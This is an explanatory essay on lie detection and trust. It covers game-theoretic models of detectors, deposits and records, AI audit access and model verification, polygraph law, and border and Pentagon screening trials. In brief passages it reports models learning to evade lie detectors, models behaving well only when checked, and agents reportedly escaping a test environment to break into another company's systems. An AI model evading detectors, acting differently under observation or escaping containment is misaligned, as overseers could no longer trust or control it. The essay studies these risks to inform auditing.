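Parfit points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that people would do even better by appearing trustworthy while remaining selfish. Others would let them into agreements, which they could break whenever that benefited them. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this, because they would sometimes fail to hide their real intentions during negotiations.

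Gauthier's reply therefore depends on how well people can detect deception. It is more convincing for average liars than for very good ones, and Wright and colleagues found that some people lie much better than others. The reply also gives people a reason to improve their acting as well as their character. A detector would have to make faking an intention harder than being trustworthy, even for people who had practised against it.

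Parfit also argues that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. In one of his examples, you and I are on a desert island, and you try to make me your slave by threatening to explode a bomb. Because you can read my intentions, I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for me to refuse and die, because I had good reason to acquire the disposition. Parfit thinks refusing would plainly be irrational.

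According to MacIntosh, Gauthier's revised theory of 1994 makes it rational to carry out an intention only if you still expect to end up better off than if you had never formed it. This rules out pointless retaliation but allows many ordinary promises. For example, the hitchhiker should pay, because he is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than he would have been without the promise. However, MacIntosh describes a case in which someone will become 80% likely to cooperate first if you make yourself certain to cooperate second. You might still have to cooperate with someone who has just cheated you. The revised theory rules out this commitment, even though the gamble could be well worth taking.

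Parfit also objects that being trustworthy helps a borrower when he negotiates a loan, perhaps in January, but he may not have to repay it until June. If he could break the promise secretly and quickly in June, it would then be better for him to lose his trustworthy disposition for just long enough to do so. Parfit accepts that this does not apply when someone is already negotiating a new agreement as an old one comes due. A lender who used a lie detector in January could judge the borrower's disposition correctly and still know little about what he will do in June, unless dispositions are hard to change.

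MacIntosh proposes that people should sometimes change what they care about. To gain from cooperation, a person would have to come to value keeping promises more than the goals he started with. A borrower who could do this would still have a reason to repay after the lender stopped using the detector. But the proposal assumes that people have a good deal of control over their values. It would not help the hitchhiker if he could not change his values before the driver left.

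### Lying more because lies get caught

In the hitchhiker's case, the detector gives the speaker a reason to change his intention. Economists have also studied cases where the facts are fixed and the speaker chooses only what to say about them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a speaker who knows whether something is true and wants the listener to act as if it is, while the listener wants to act on the truth. A detector flags each lie with probability *q*.

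Suppose 100 customers ask a builder whether he will start work on Monday. He intends to start for 30 of them but wants all 100 to hire him. A customer will hire him if the chance that he will start is at least 50%. He decides in advance how often to lie, and the customers know this policy but not which of them he is lying to.

Without a detector, his best policy is to promise service to all 30 customers he intends to serve and to 30 of the other 70. Each promise then has a 50% chance of being true, so 60 customers hire him and he fails to serve half of them. If he lied to any more people, nobody would believe him.

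Now suppose that a detector catches 40% of lies. If the builder kept the same policy, the detector would catch 12 of his 30 lies, and a promise that passed would be 62.5% likely to be true. But he can now lie to 50 people, because the detector will catch 20 of those lies and leave 30, as before. He still gets 60 customers and still lets 30 down.

This works until he is lying to all 70 customers he does not intend to serve. Let *μ* be the share of customers he intends to serve, and let *t*, which here no longer means the true positive rate, be the lowest chance of a start that a customer will accept. The detection rate at which he runs out of additional lies is:

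*q** = 1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

With *μ* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, *q** is about 0.57. Below this rate, the customers gain nothing from the detector. Above it, a better detector helps them and harms the builder:

| Lies the detector catches | Lies to customers he won't serve | Lies caught among these | Customers he lets down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 57% | 70 | 40 | 30 |
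| 80% | 67 | 53 | 17 |

In the last row, the builder also tells about 17 of the 30 customers he does intend to serve that he will not start on Monday. If the detector flags this lie, the customer learns that he will start and hires him. If it does not, the lie makes his other refusals less believable, so those customers hire him too. It is hard to imagine a real builder doing this. If he promised everyone that he would start on Monday, an 80% detector would still help, because it would catch 56 of his 70 lies and he would let down only 14 customers.

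The threshold depends heavily on how confident the listener needs to be. At *q**, a promise that passes is just reliable enough even if the speaker lies whenever he has something to hide. If the builder's customers wanted to be 95% sure, the threshold would rise from 57% to about 98%. A detector that caught 73.2% of lies would be useless to them, although it would help customers satisfied with even odds. The strong hope requires high confidence, so it is especially vulnerable to speakers who adapt to the detector.

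The result assumes that the detector never flags an honest statement, that a builder who is caught loses only that customer, and that he keeps to his chosen policy even when an extra lie would win him more work. In a revised paper with the same title, Min and Ederer (2025) relax some of these assumptions. If the detector catches too few lies to help the listener and false alarms are rare enough, the listener still gains nothing, while the speaker loses a little.

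The assumption about commitment is harder to defend. A single borrower who asks for one loan has no policy that the lender could know. A company whose chatbot makes thousands of promises might have such a policy, if outsiders could measure how often the promises were false. Min and Ederer therefore also consider a speaker who can sometimes depart from the announced policy. The earlier results still hold if the policy is binding often enough.

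With less commitment, a better detector can even harm the listener. In one of Min and Ederer's examples, the favourable statement is true a third of the time, the listener acts on it only if it is at least 50% likely to be true, and the policy is binding a third of the time. The listener's benefit rises until the detector catches about 25% of lies. Up to that point, the listener does not act on any favourable statement, so the speaker does best by denying favourable facts and hoping that the detector will expose the lie. Just above 25%, detection makes favourable statements believable enough for the speaker to exploit. The listener's benefit then falls back to its level without a detector, and rises again only when the detector catches more than half of lies.

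Like the builder's false refusals, this behaviour is a reason to be cautious about applying the model to real promises. Min and Ederer also note that Dziuda and Salas, who studied speakers unable to commit, found that detection reduced lying. The model does show that we cannot calculate a detector's benefit by assuming that people will lie as often after its introduction as before.

Vague statements are a more familiar way to get round a detector. Suppose the builder can say "I may or may not start on Monday". He could say this to the 30 customers he intends to serve and to 30 others, and truthfully tell the remaining 40 that he will not start. The 60 who hear the vague answer would know that he will start for half of them, so they would hire him. He has told no lies, so even a perfect detector cannot help them. Min and Ederer find that detection can also become useless when there are three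 or more possibilities, such as starting on Monday, later in the week or never, because learning that one answer is a lie does not reveal which of the others is true.

### When the speaker and listener partly agree

The builder wants every customer to hire him, whatever he intends to do. Many speakers share more of their listeners' interests than he does. For example, a borrower may want a large loan but not one so large that he is bound to default, so he has some reason to be honest about what he can repay.

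*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a speaker and a listener whose interests partly align. The speaker has no binding policy, and a detector sometimes reveals when a statement is false. Full honesty can then be an equilibrium, meaning neither side would gain by behaving differently on its own. This is possible even with some detectors that catch fewer than half of lies. With the builder, by contrast, a detector that caught half of lies would not help the customers.

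Better detection does not always help in Balbuzanov's model either. If speakers can make only precise statements, full honesty is possible with a perfect detector and at some intermediate detection rates, but not at every rate in between. If they can also be vague, full honesty is possible with any detector above a certain accuracy. Vagueness makes honesty easier to sustain in this model, whereas it lets the builder escape detection altogether. Judging a detector therefore requires considering what the speaker wants.

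Even where an honest equilibrium is possible, people may not reach it. Min and Ederer point out that models without commitment tend to have many equilibria, which makes it hard to predict the effect of a better detector. A lender would need to know the detector's accuracy, the borrower's interests, and how borrowers expect lenders to respond to a flag, since a borrower who expects lenders to ignore flags has little reason to be honest.

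Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training a language model with a lie detector can lead it either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### Deposits, contracts and records

The son of the person facing the toxin suggests another way to get the money. His father could sign a legal agreement to give everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he does not drink. This would give him a reason to drink, so he could sincerely intend to do it. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements because they would spoil the puzzle, but a lender has no reason to forbid them.

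A deposit works the same way. If a borrower leaves a watch that is worth more to him than the $1,000 he owes, he does better by repaying and getting it back. The lender does not need to know what the borrower intends in January, because the watch will still give the borrower a reason to repay in June. But many people who need a loan have nothing valuable to leave, and a borrower who always meant to repay may lose his watch because he lost his job.

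A contract requires less from the borrower at the start, but the lender has to be able to enforce it. The hitchhiker's driver asked for sincerity because going to court was too much trouble. A court order is also worth little against someone with no money. And a contract can cover only what the parties thought to include and what a court could later establish. For example, it would be easier to prove that a borrower had not paid $1,000 by 30 June than that a financial adviser had not been impartial.

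A lender could instead refuse a loan to anyone the detector flags and also keep their deposit as a penalty. Suppose a borrower would gain $1,000 by taking a loan and not repaying it. If the detector catches 73.2% of lies, lying stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about $366. If it catches 31%, the penalty has to exceed about $2,226. With a large enough penalty, even a weak detector can discourage selfish liars, which is why it matters so much that the builder in Ederer and Min's model faces no penalty.

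But honest people also pay the penalty when the detector wrongly flags them. Suppose it catches 45% of lies and flags 15% of honest statements. The penalty would have to exceed about $1,222, so an honest borrower would lose about $183 on average and also risk losing the loan. Some honest borrowers would refuse to take the test. The lender might then have a larger share of dishonest applicants than before, because people who are good at passing would have less to fear.

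Penalties for lying need not produce complete honesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies speakers who find bigger lies increasingly costly. In the equilibria Kartik concentrates on, the listener can infer the truth from what speakers with less to boast about say, but cannot tell apart the claims of those with the most to boast about. Min and Ederer summarise this research as finding that most speakers exaggerate, but only up to a point. A lender who understood this could discount borrowers' claims without accusing anyone of lying.

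The main advantage of a working lie detector over a deposit or a contract is that it could distinguish a dishonest borrower from an unlucky one, whereas a penalty for not repaying falls on both. However, the lender can tell whether the money has arrived far more reliably than anyone can tell whether the borrower was lying. The penalty also gives the borrower a reason to repay when the money is due, which may matter more to the lender than knowing what he intended months earlier.

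A borrower's record can show whether he tends to repay, including whether he carries out his intentions. It also gives him a reason to repay this loan if he wants another. Parfit accepts that Gauthier's argument may apply in that situation. A record is less useful for someone who has never borrowed or never expects to borrow again. A fraudster may also repay several small loans to get a large one.

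These grounds for trust work differently for a language model. A model has no property to leave as a deposit and no money to lose, so a deposit or contract would have to bind the company that runs it. The company would then have a reason to check the model and correct bad behaviour, whether or not the model had intended to keep its promise. A record of the model's conduct could be much longer than any borrower's, because thousands of copies can do the same task. But the record might be out of date as soon as the company retrained the model, and a model that behaved well only when it expected to be checked could build an excellent record.

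Detection may be most useful to a listener who already has some other reason for trust. When the builder intended to serve 30% of his customers, a detector had to catch more than 57% of lies before it helped them. If deposits or the fear of a bad reputation led him to intend to serve 45%, the threshold would fall to about 18%. A detector too weak to help customers in the first case could therefore help them in the second.

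## Who can run the test and what its result may decide

A borrower might show a lender a certificate saying that he passed a lie-detector test. The lender would need to know who tested him, what they asked and how many times he took the test. If the test catches 73.2% of lies and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it five times has a 79% chance of passing at least once, and he can hide the failures.

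AI companies are in much the same position as this borrower. A company that says its model has no hidden goals also owns the model, decides who may test it and often decides which results to publish. Outsiders can rely on a test only if the tester had enough access to the model and the tested model is the one the company uses.

### What a tester needs from an AI company

A tester who has only a model's outputs can ask follow-up questions, compare answers from different conversations and use a second model to judge the replies. If the company also provides the probability of each word, the tester can use the more sensitive version of the unrelated-questions method. Probes need the model's activations, and a tester who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a copy and record them without trusting the company to report them. The tester can also retrain the copy to see whether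 it is hiding something.

Companies have reasons to refuse access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that it can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to copy some of its abilities. They also describe how little access investigators got after OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

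Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model matters for detecting its lies. They trained classifiers on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using conversations from Liars' Bench in which the models judged whether simple statements were true after being told either to be honest or to deceive. At the lowest level of access, a classifier received only the question and the reply. The next level added a summary of the probabilities the model gave the words in its reply. Six further levels added activations one layer at a time, starting near the output.

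The researchers also varied the size of the classifier, which mattered little, and the number of labelled conversations it learned from, which mattered more. The average AUROC was:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor might get most of the benefit from a single layer. A company may be more willing to give access to one layer than to hand over its weights.

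The value of access varied between models. With the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. These scores are surprisingly good for a small classifier that uses only word counts and can encode few facts. It had probably learned how models word their replies when told to lie.

The classifiers did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind they had learned from and 0.67 on the others. On lies in which a model changes its answer because the user seems to intend harm, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing. Doubtful labels may explain part of that failure, since Cooney and colleagues found many in this part of Liars' Bench. But training on more conversations also tended to lower scores on unfamiliar lies, and more access did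 the same for some kinds. So a law giving auditors access to a model's activations would do little to help them detect false promises unless someone had also collected examples of false promises.

### Proving which model was tested

A company could give the auditor one model and the public another, or retrain the model after the audit. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file, can reveal either, because changing even one of the model's weights would almost certainly change the code. The auditor records the hash of the weights they tested, and anyone who can compute the hash of the weights on the company's servers can compare the two.

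However, the company controls those servers. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, using a key that their owner cannot easily extract, and this record could include the hash. The auditor would then have to trust the processor's maker instead of the AI company. The record would also need to cover the system prompt and the tools available to the model, because changing either can change its behavior.

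It takes less work to send the same prompts to the public service and the audited copy, and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution but would probably miss a change that affected the model only in rare situations, which may be the ones an auditor worries about.

A dishonest company could also falsify the test results. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, each of which sorted lists of five numbers into two classes. To hide a classifier's real answer, the simulated developer reported its answer to a similar list. An auditor who saw only the reported class could do no better than guess which answers were false. Seeing the score behind each answer and the classifier's internal layers together raised the auditor's AUROC for detecting false answers by an average of about 0.19. These classifiers are tiny compared with a language model, so the size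 of the improvement may not carry over. Still, a complete set of activations that fits the question is harder to fake than a single word or number.

### Courts, employers and the EU

Alain Béland and Bruce Phillips, on trial in Canada for conspiring to commit a robbery, wanted to use the polygraph much as the borrower wants to use his certificate. A witness had implicated them, but they denied the charge and asked to reopen their defence to present polygraph results. In *R v Béland* (1987), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to two that such evidence is generally inadmissible.

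Justice McIntyre, for the majority, relied mainly on general rules of evidence, such as the rule against "oath-helping", which stops a party from introducing evidence just to show that a witness is truthful. He also thought that judges and juries could assess credibility without an expert. Both objections would apply even to a much more accurate lie detector. Justice La Forest agreed with the result but was more concerned that the polygraph's mystique would influence jurors too much. Justice Wilson, dissenting, argued that the case depended on whether to believe the informer or the defendants, so excluding the polygraph results would deny the men a full defence.

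The US Supreme Court considered a similar request in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). A urine test had found methamphetamine in an airman, Edward Scheffer, but a polygraph examiner saw no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. A military rule excluded all polygraph evidence, and eight of the nine justices held that the rule did not violate Scheffer's right to present a defence. Justice Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Justice Kennedy agreed with the outcome, but noted that the government was stressing the polygraph's inaccuracy in court while using it to make vital security decisions.

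In both cases the defendants wanted the court to count a passed test in their favor. If a detector's threshold is set to limit false alarms, a pass is weaker evidence of honesty than a flag is of deception, so the courts were refusing the less informative result.

Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers in the United States may not ask staff or job applicants to take a lie-detector test. The Act does not apply to government employers, and it has exceptions for some security firms and drug companies. An employer investigating a theft may ask an employee whom it reasonably suspects of involvement to take a polygraph test, but it may not dismiss them because of the result without other evidence. The Act covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs, but its regulations exclude written honesty tests, so it is unclear whether it would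 cover software that looks for lies in an applicant's emails.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if police, border or asylum authorities use them as "polygraphs or similar tools". It does not ban them. Developers will have to test a system's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can supervise it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. These systems must also go on an EU register, in a section the public cannot see.

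A stricter rule may apply to an employer's lie detector. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's *intentions*, but only from biometric data such as their face or voice. The ban therefore probably does not cover software that analyzes only text.

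### The border guard on the screen

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that included a lie detector for travellers. Before setting out, travellers would upload their documents and answer questions from an animated border guard, such as what they had packed, while a webcam recorded their faces. The project used Silent Talker, a program from Manchester Metropolitan University that, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA*, calculated a deception score from video. The program looked for microexpressions, which its inventors treated as signs of lying. iBorderCtrl combined this score with checks on the traveller's documents and identity, and human guards could then question higher-risk travellers more closely.

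Volunteers tried the system in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In an early test, 32 people told the truth or lied as instructed, and the system's developers reported accuracy of about 76%. With so few people, the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. Critics also objected to the reliance on microexpressions and to screening whole populations in which few people are lying. In 2019 a journalist from The Intercept answered the questions honestly at the border between Serbia and Hungary, and the system classed four of her 16 answers as false.

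Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that funded the project for its ethical and legal assessments and its results. The agency refused most of the request and Breyer sued. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to release some material about the general legal and ethical questions, but could withhold much of the rest to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023, so outsiders still could not examine much of the evidence for the lie detector. Neither court decided whether it worked or whether a border agency could lawfully use it.

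Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026) includes iBorderCtrl among several lie-detection trials that quietly came to nothing.

### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon is considering a similar system, in which sensors would take readings without touching a person and AI software would score them. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the US government, has requested $6.42 million for fiscal 2027 for a programme called Polygraph Next, or Polygraph+. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the plan continues until 2031. The agency would use the system to vet staff and find "insider threats", people who might misuse their access.

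In 2023, the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart rate and breathing with ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, facial temperature and pore activity. The Pentagon has also been using standard polygraphs more often to look for the sources of press leaks. By September 2026 it had tested about 50 officers on the Joint Staff.

It is less clear now than it was in the summer what Polygraph Next will include. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes DCSA slides from 2021 to 2025 about AI models that looked for "deceptive speech" and judged people's emotions. One slide from May 2025 shows an animated interviewer questioning a job applicant while a camera and microphone feed several language models. In July 2026 a Pentagon official was still defending AI analysis of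 deception, and said the models had been trained mostly on data from volunteers in laboratory studies.

On 30 September, however, DCSA said its active research for a project called "Modernizing Polygraph" did not use generative AI, large language models, microexpressions or voice analysis. It did not mention other kinds of AI that might look for deceptive speech, and two days later it declined to explain the project's scope. The statement does not rule out automated scoring of heart rate or breathing, which was in the budget request. Congress had not approved that request by late September. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had still not settled the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 funding by 17 November, so the $6.42 million was presumably still awaiting approval.

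Digital Trends reports that DCSA expects remote sensing to speed up tests and avoid inconsistencies in how examiners attach the equipment. It notes that the agency has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the polygraph's underlying problems. Even perfect sensors would pick up an honest person's fear of a false accusation. Training the software on old polygraph tests would not solve this either because, as the lawyer Kyri Kotsoglou argues in Clubic, nobody knows which of the people in those tests were lying.

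### What people do when software accuses someone

A lender who has a lie detector may ignore it, follow it blindly or use it to confirm what he already thinks. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with statements of intention. The researchers asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the following weekend, then to write a convincing false account of an activity they had not planned. After quality checks, 1,536 statements remained, half of them false. The researchers used these to train and test a classifier based on Google's language model BERT.

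The classifier was right about 66.9% of the statements. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements. Then 2,040 other people each read one statement and decided whether to call it a lie. They knew that half the statements were lies. A correct decision earned them £0.50, and an accusation could cost the writer a £2 bonus, even if the statement was true.

The researchers divided these judges into four groups of 510. One group had no detector, and another always saw its verdict. The other two could request the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers gave it to only one of them, so that they could see whether people who ask for a verdict are more suspicious to begin with. The numbers of accusations in the other three groups work out as follows:

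| | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict always shown | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict available on request | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Without a detector, people accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half were lying. Always showing the detector's verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and barely changed the number of false ones. Making the verdict available on request also doubled the correct accusations but added 21 false ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and people who could request the verdict were right only 51% of the time overall, no better than guessing.

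About 31% of the people who could obtain a verdict asked for it. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of them made the accusation, compared with 40% of the people who saw the same verdict without asking. Among those who asked but did not receive a verdict, 28% made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who did not ask. The difference was not statistically significant, so the people who asked were probably not much more suspicious than the others. They may have trusted the software more, or found it easier to accuse someone when they could blame a machine. People were more likely to ask if they thought the software was better than they were at detecting lies.

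A lender who buys a lie detector has asked for its verdicts, so he may behave more like the 85% than the 40%. He would also tend to believe a verdict of "truth". In the experiment, 94% of those who asked for a verdict accepted it when it was "truth", although about 27% of the statements the classifier labeled true were lies. If only one statement in ten had been a lie, about 84% of the statements it labeled as lies would have been true.

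The experiment had low stakes, and the judges could not question the writers or check their stories. A bank would probably take more care over a large loan. But staff who must explain each decision to a manager may find it safer to follow the software than to overrule it.

### Reasons to use a result, and reasons not to

The best argument for automated scoring is consistency. Two polygraph examiners may read the same chart differently, while software applies the same rule to everyone, and a tester can measure how often that rule fails. Consistency makes bias easier to find but does not remove it. If the software tends to flag people from a particular group, it will do so in every office that uses it.

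Lie detectors that work badly may also encourage honesty. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called voice-stress analysis useless. In a sarcastic aside quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, it said that a cardboard box covered in foil would be much cheaper and could still get people to tell the truth if they believed it was a working lie detector. Someone who confesses because he thinks the machine has caught him may also reveal something an investigator can check, such as where he hid a document.

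These benefits depend on people believing in the test more than the evidence justifies, so they may disappear if people learn how often liars pass. The pressure that produces true confessions can also produce false ones. Marion Oswald, a law professor, says in Qubit that polygraph tests for leaks serve mainly to intimidate people and extract confessions. An agency that wanted a test for this purpose would have little reason to make it more accurate.

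False accusations are the most serious objection to testing people on a large scale. The American Polygraph Association claims that the test is 80% to 94% accurate. Clubic points out that a test with that accuracy could wrongly accuse tens of thousands of the Pentagon's about 2.8 million employees. A result can harm someone even if it was only meant to prompt further questions. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), Dan Meyer discusses reports that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had failed a polygraph. He says nobody really fails one, because the only possible results are detection and non-detection.

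Remote sensing strengthens the privacy objection. A person can refuse to wear a blood-pressure cuff, but may not notice a camera that measures their pulse. DCSA also plans to store data centrally and analyse it for new signs of deception, so a recording from one interview might affect a software assessment of that person years later.

The security lawyer Mark Zaid raises a different problem in Military Times. Examiners now interpret the polygraph's readings themselves, but the new software would give them an assessment. If an examiner agrees with it, the result may look like two independent judgements when the examiner has merely followed the software. Agencies could reduce this risk by having examiners record their own judgement before seeing the software's score.

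Some of these objections matter less when the speaker is an AI model, because a false alarm does not end anyone's career. Privacy still matters if the auditor reads real users' conversations. Relying too much on a pass may be more dangerous with a model than with a person, because a company can deploy the model to millions of people at once. If regulators accepted a pass as grounds for deployment, companies would have an incentive to repeat tests until the model passed. Regulators could require companies to register each test in advance and report every result, which would also solve the lender's problem with the borrower's certificate.
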